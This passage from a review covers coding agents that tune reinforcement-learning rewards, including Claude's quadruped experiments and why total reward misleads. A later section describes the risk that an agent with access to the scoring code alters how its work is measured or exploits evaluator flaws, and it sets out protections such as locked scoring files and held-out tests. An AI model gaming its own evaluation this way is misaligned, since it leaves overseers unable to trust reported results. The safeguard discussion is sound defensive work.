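Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, now carry out the whole tuning loop. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, March 2026) describes one such project, in which Claude ran more than 70 experiments on a simulated twelve-motor quadruped that had to follow commanded velocities over rough ground. People chose the broad topics, such as which learning methods to tune. Claude edited weights, started and stopped training runs, read the logs and planned the next batch. It also copied four reward terms from publicly available code, including one for a diagonal gait.

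These are the main runs from the later batches:

| Main change | Weights on speed and turning | Total reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate penalties, stronger gait term | 5 and 2.5 | 116.3 | 0.29 |
| Heavier tracking weights | 7 and 3.5 | 168.4 | 0.27 |
| Gait weight halved | 7 and 3.5 | 156.3 | 0.271 |
| Stronger height and orientation penalties | 7 and 3.5 | 153.0 | 0.266 |
| Stronger penalty on uneven foot timing | 7 and 3.5 | 153.4 | **0.263** |
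| Tracking weights raised again | 8 and 4 | **174.1** | 0.282 |

The last run earned the most reward but had a larger velocity error than the run above it, so ranking the runs by total reward would have selected the wrong one.

The totals are not comparable because they depend on the weights. Raising the tracking weights from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4 multiplies both tracking terms by 8/7. These terms supply nearly all of the total, so a robot that moved as before would have scored about 153.4 × 8/7, or 175. The new policy's 174.1 therefore does not indicate improvement. Lowering the weight on a positive term reduces the total. Halving the gait weight cut it by 12 points and left the velocity error almost unchanged.

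Velocity error exposed the problem because it does not depend on the weights. As a second check, Khandelwal and Gupta describe dividing each reward term by its weight before comparing runs. For the tracking term, this gave about 0.88 with a weight of either 5 or 7, so the higher reward did not come from better tracking. Six practitioners in the survey by Booth and colleagues plotted the return from a changing reward and could have made the same mistake.

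The agent's F was therefore velocity error, which does not measure how the robot walks. The agent halved the weight on the gait term because this gave the robot more freedom to match the commanded speed. It kept the term, though, because reducing the weight further to 0.25 increased the error. It also strengthened the penalties on height and orientation, because a steadier body tracked velocity better. As in the searches by Faust and colleagues, terms that were not part of F stayed in the reward when they improved F. Doubling the torque penalty made training unstable, and the agent did not keep that change.

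One of the two learning methods in the record produced robots that lasted full episodes without falling, but their velocity error stayed above 1.4 because they were standing still. This method would have looked successful under an F that measured only survival.

The small differences between the best runs should be treated with caution. Khandelwal and Gupta report that the best result was reproduced five times, but they name only three runs. The repeat they list has the same reward and velocity error as the original, which suggests that both used the same random seed. If so, the repeats show that the computation is reliable, but not that 0.263 is really better than 0.266. The paper also gives two different errors for the weights of 7 and 3.5, about 0.32 in one passage and 0.27 in its list of runs. It includes no comparison with a person doing the same work.

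Krafton AI's *Prompt-to-Policy* (2026) is software that runs a similar loop. A user describes a behavior, such as a backflip, and a language model writes the reward and a program to judge the result. PPO trains policies with several seeds and settings. The judging program and a video judge evaluate the policies, and after a failure an agent revises the reward and the learning settings. The project's public description includes no results. The two judges can catch different faults, but if the model misunderstands the request, it may put the same mistake into both the reward and the judging program.

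### Agents that can reach the scoring code

An ordinary search over weights cannot change F, but a coding agent might, because F is usually a file in the same project. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, an overview of agents for physical machines, warns that an agent with such access may change how its work is measured. The overview covers HARBOR, a system in which agents write the task environment and training scripts as well as the reward. In real-robot tests on four tasks, policies trained in one of its simulators succeeded in at most two of ten trials per task, while policies from three others succeeded in four to nine. Real trials are valuable for such a system because they test policies outside the environment the agent wrote.

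The simplest protection is to prevent the agent from changing the scoring. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) does this in ARBO, a reward search in which an agent can consult every earlier candidate and its training curves. A separate program trains the policies, computes F and adds the results to a record that the agent can read but not change. On ten two-handed manipulation tasks, ARBO's average success rate was 29.9 percent above the average of the competing methods, so the agent did not need control over the scoring to search well. However, ARBO's agent receives the evaluation metric in the task description, whereas Eureka's language model saw only the values of F. This gives ARBO's agent more opportunity to exploit a loophole in the metric.

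Other projects hide more of the evaluation from the agent. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 51 robotics tasks. In one group of tasks, the agent must set up the training of a humanoid controller, and a separate program scores the finished controller with physics, delays and sensor noise that the agent has not seen. *SEAR* (2026) also grades final policies using simulator states and rules that the agent cannot access.

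Xiao and colleagues have an agent design a visual test for whether a zip tie is fastened. The agent may study the test's mistakes on a set of labeled images, but it may not train on those images or change how the program calculates the score. Studying the mistakes helps the agent improve the test, but after many revisions the images are no longer fully held out. A second set that the agent never sees would provide a held-out check.

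Google Cloud gives similar advice to users of AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps those that score well. The company warns that the search may get artificially high scores by exploiting flaws in the evaluator, such as numerical errors or leaked test data. It recommends keeping the scoring logic in a separate file hidden from the model, checking that the model has changed only the code it may edit, and testing the winners on held-out data after the search. It also recommends fixed random seeds. These make scores repeatable, but the search can overfit to them, which makes the held-out test more important.

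The guidance also warns of two problems with weighted sums. If F combines several sub-scores, the search may raise one without improving the rest. Google Cloud advises users to lower the weight on that sub-score, which may take two or three trial runs. If F includes a penalty, the search may incur it to gain more elsewhere, and the advice is to raise the penalty substantially. In both cases a person is again tuning by trial and error, but the weights are those in F and each trial is a whole search instead of one training run.

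Hidden scoring and held-out data also do not fix an incomplete F. In the earlier speed example, a search could find the harmful weight of 0.1 just by comparing scores, without reading or changing the scoring code.
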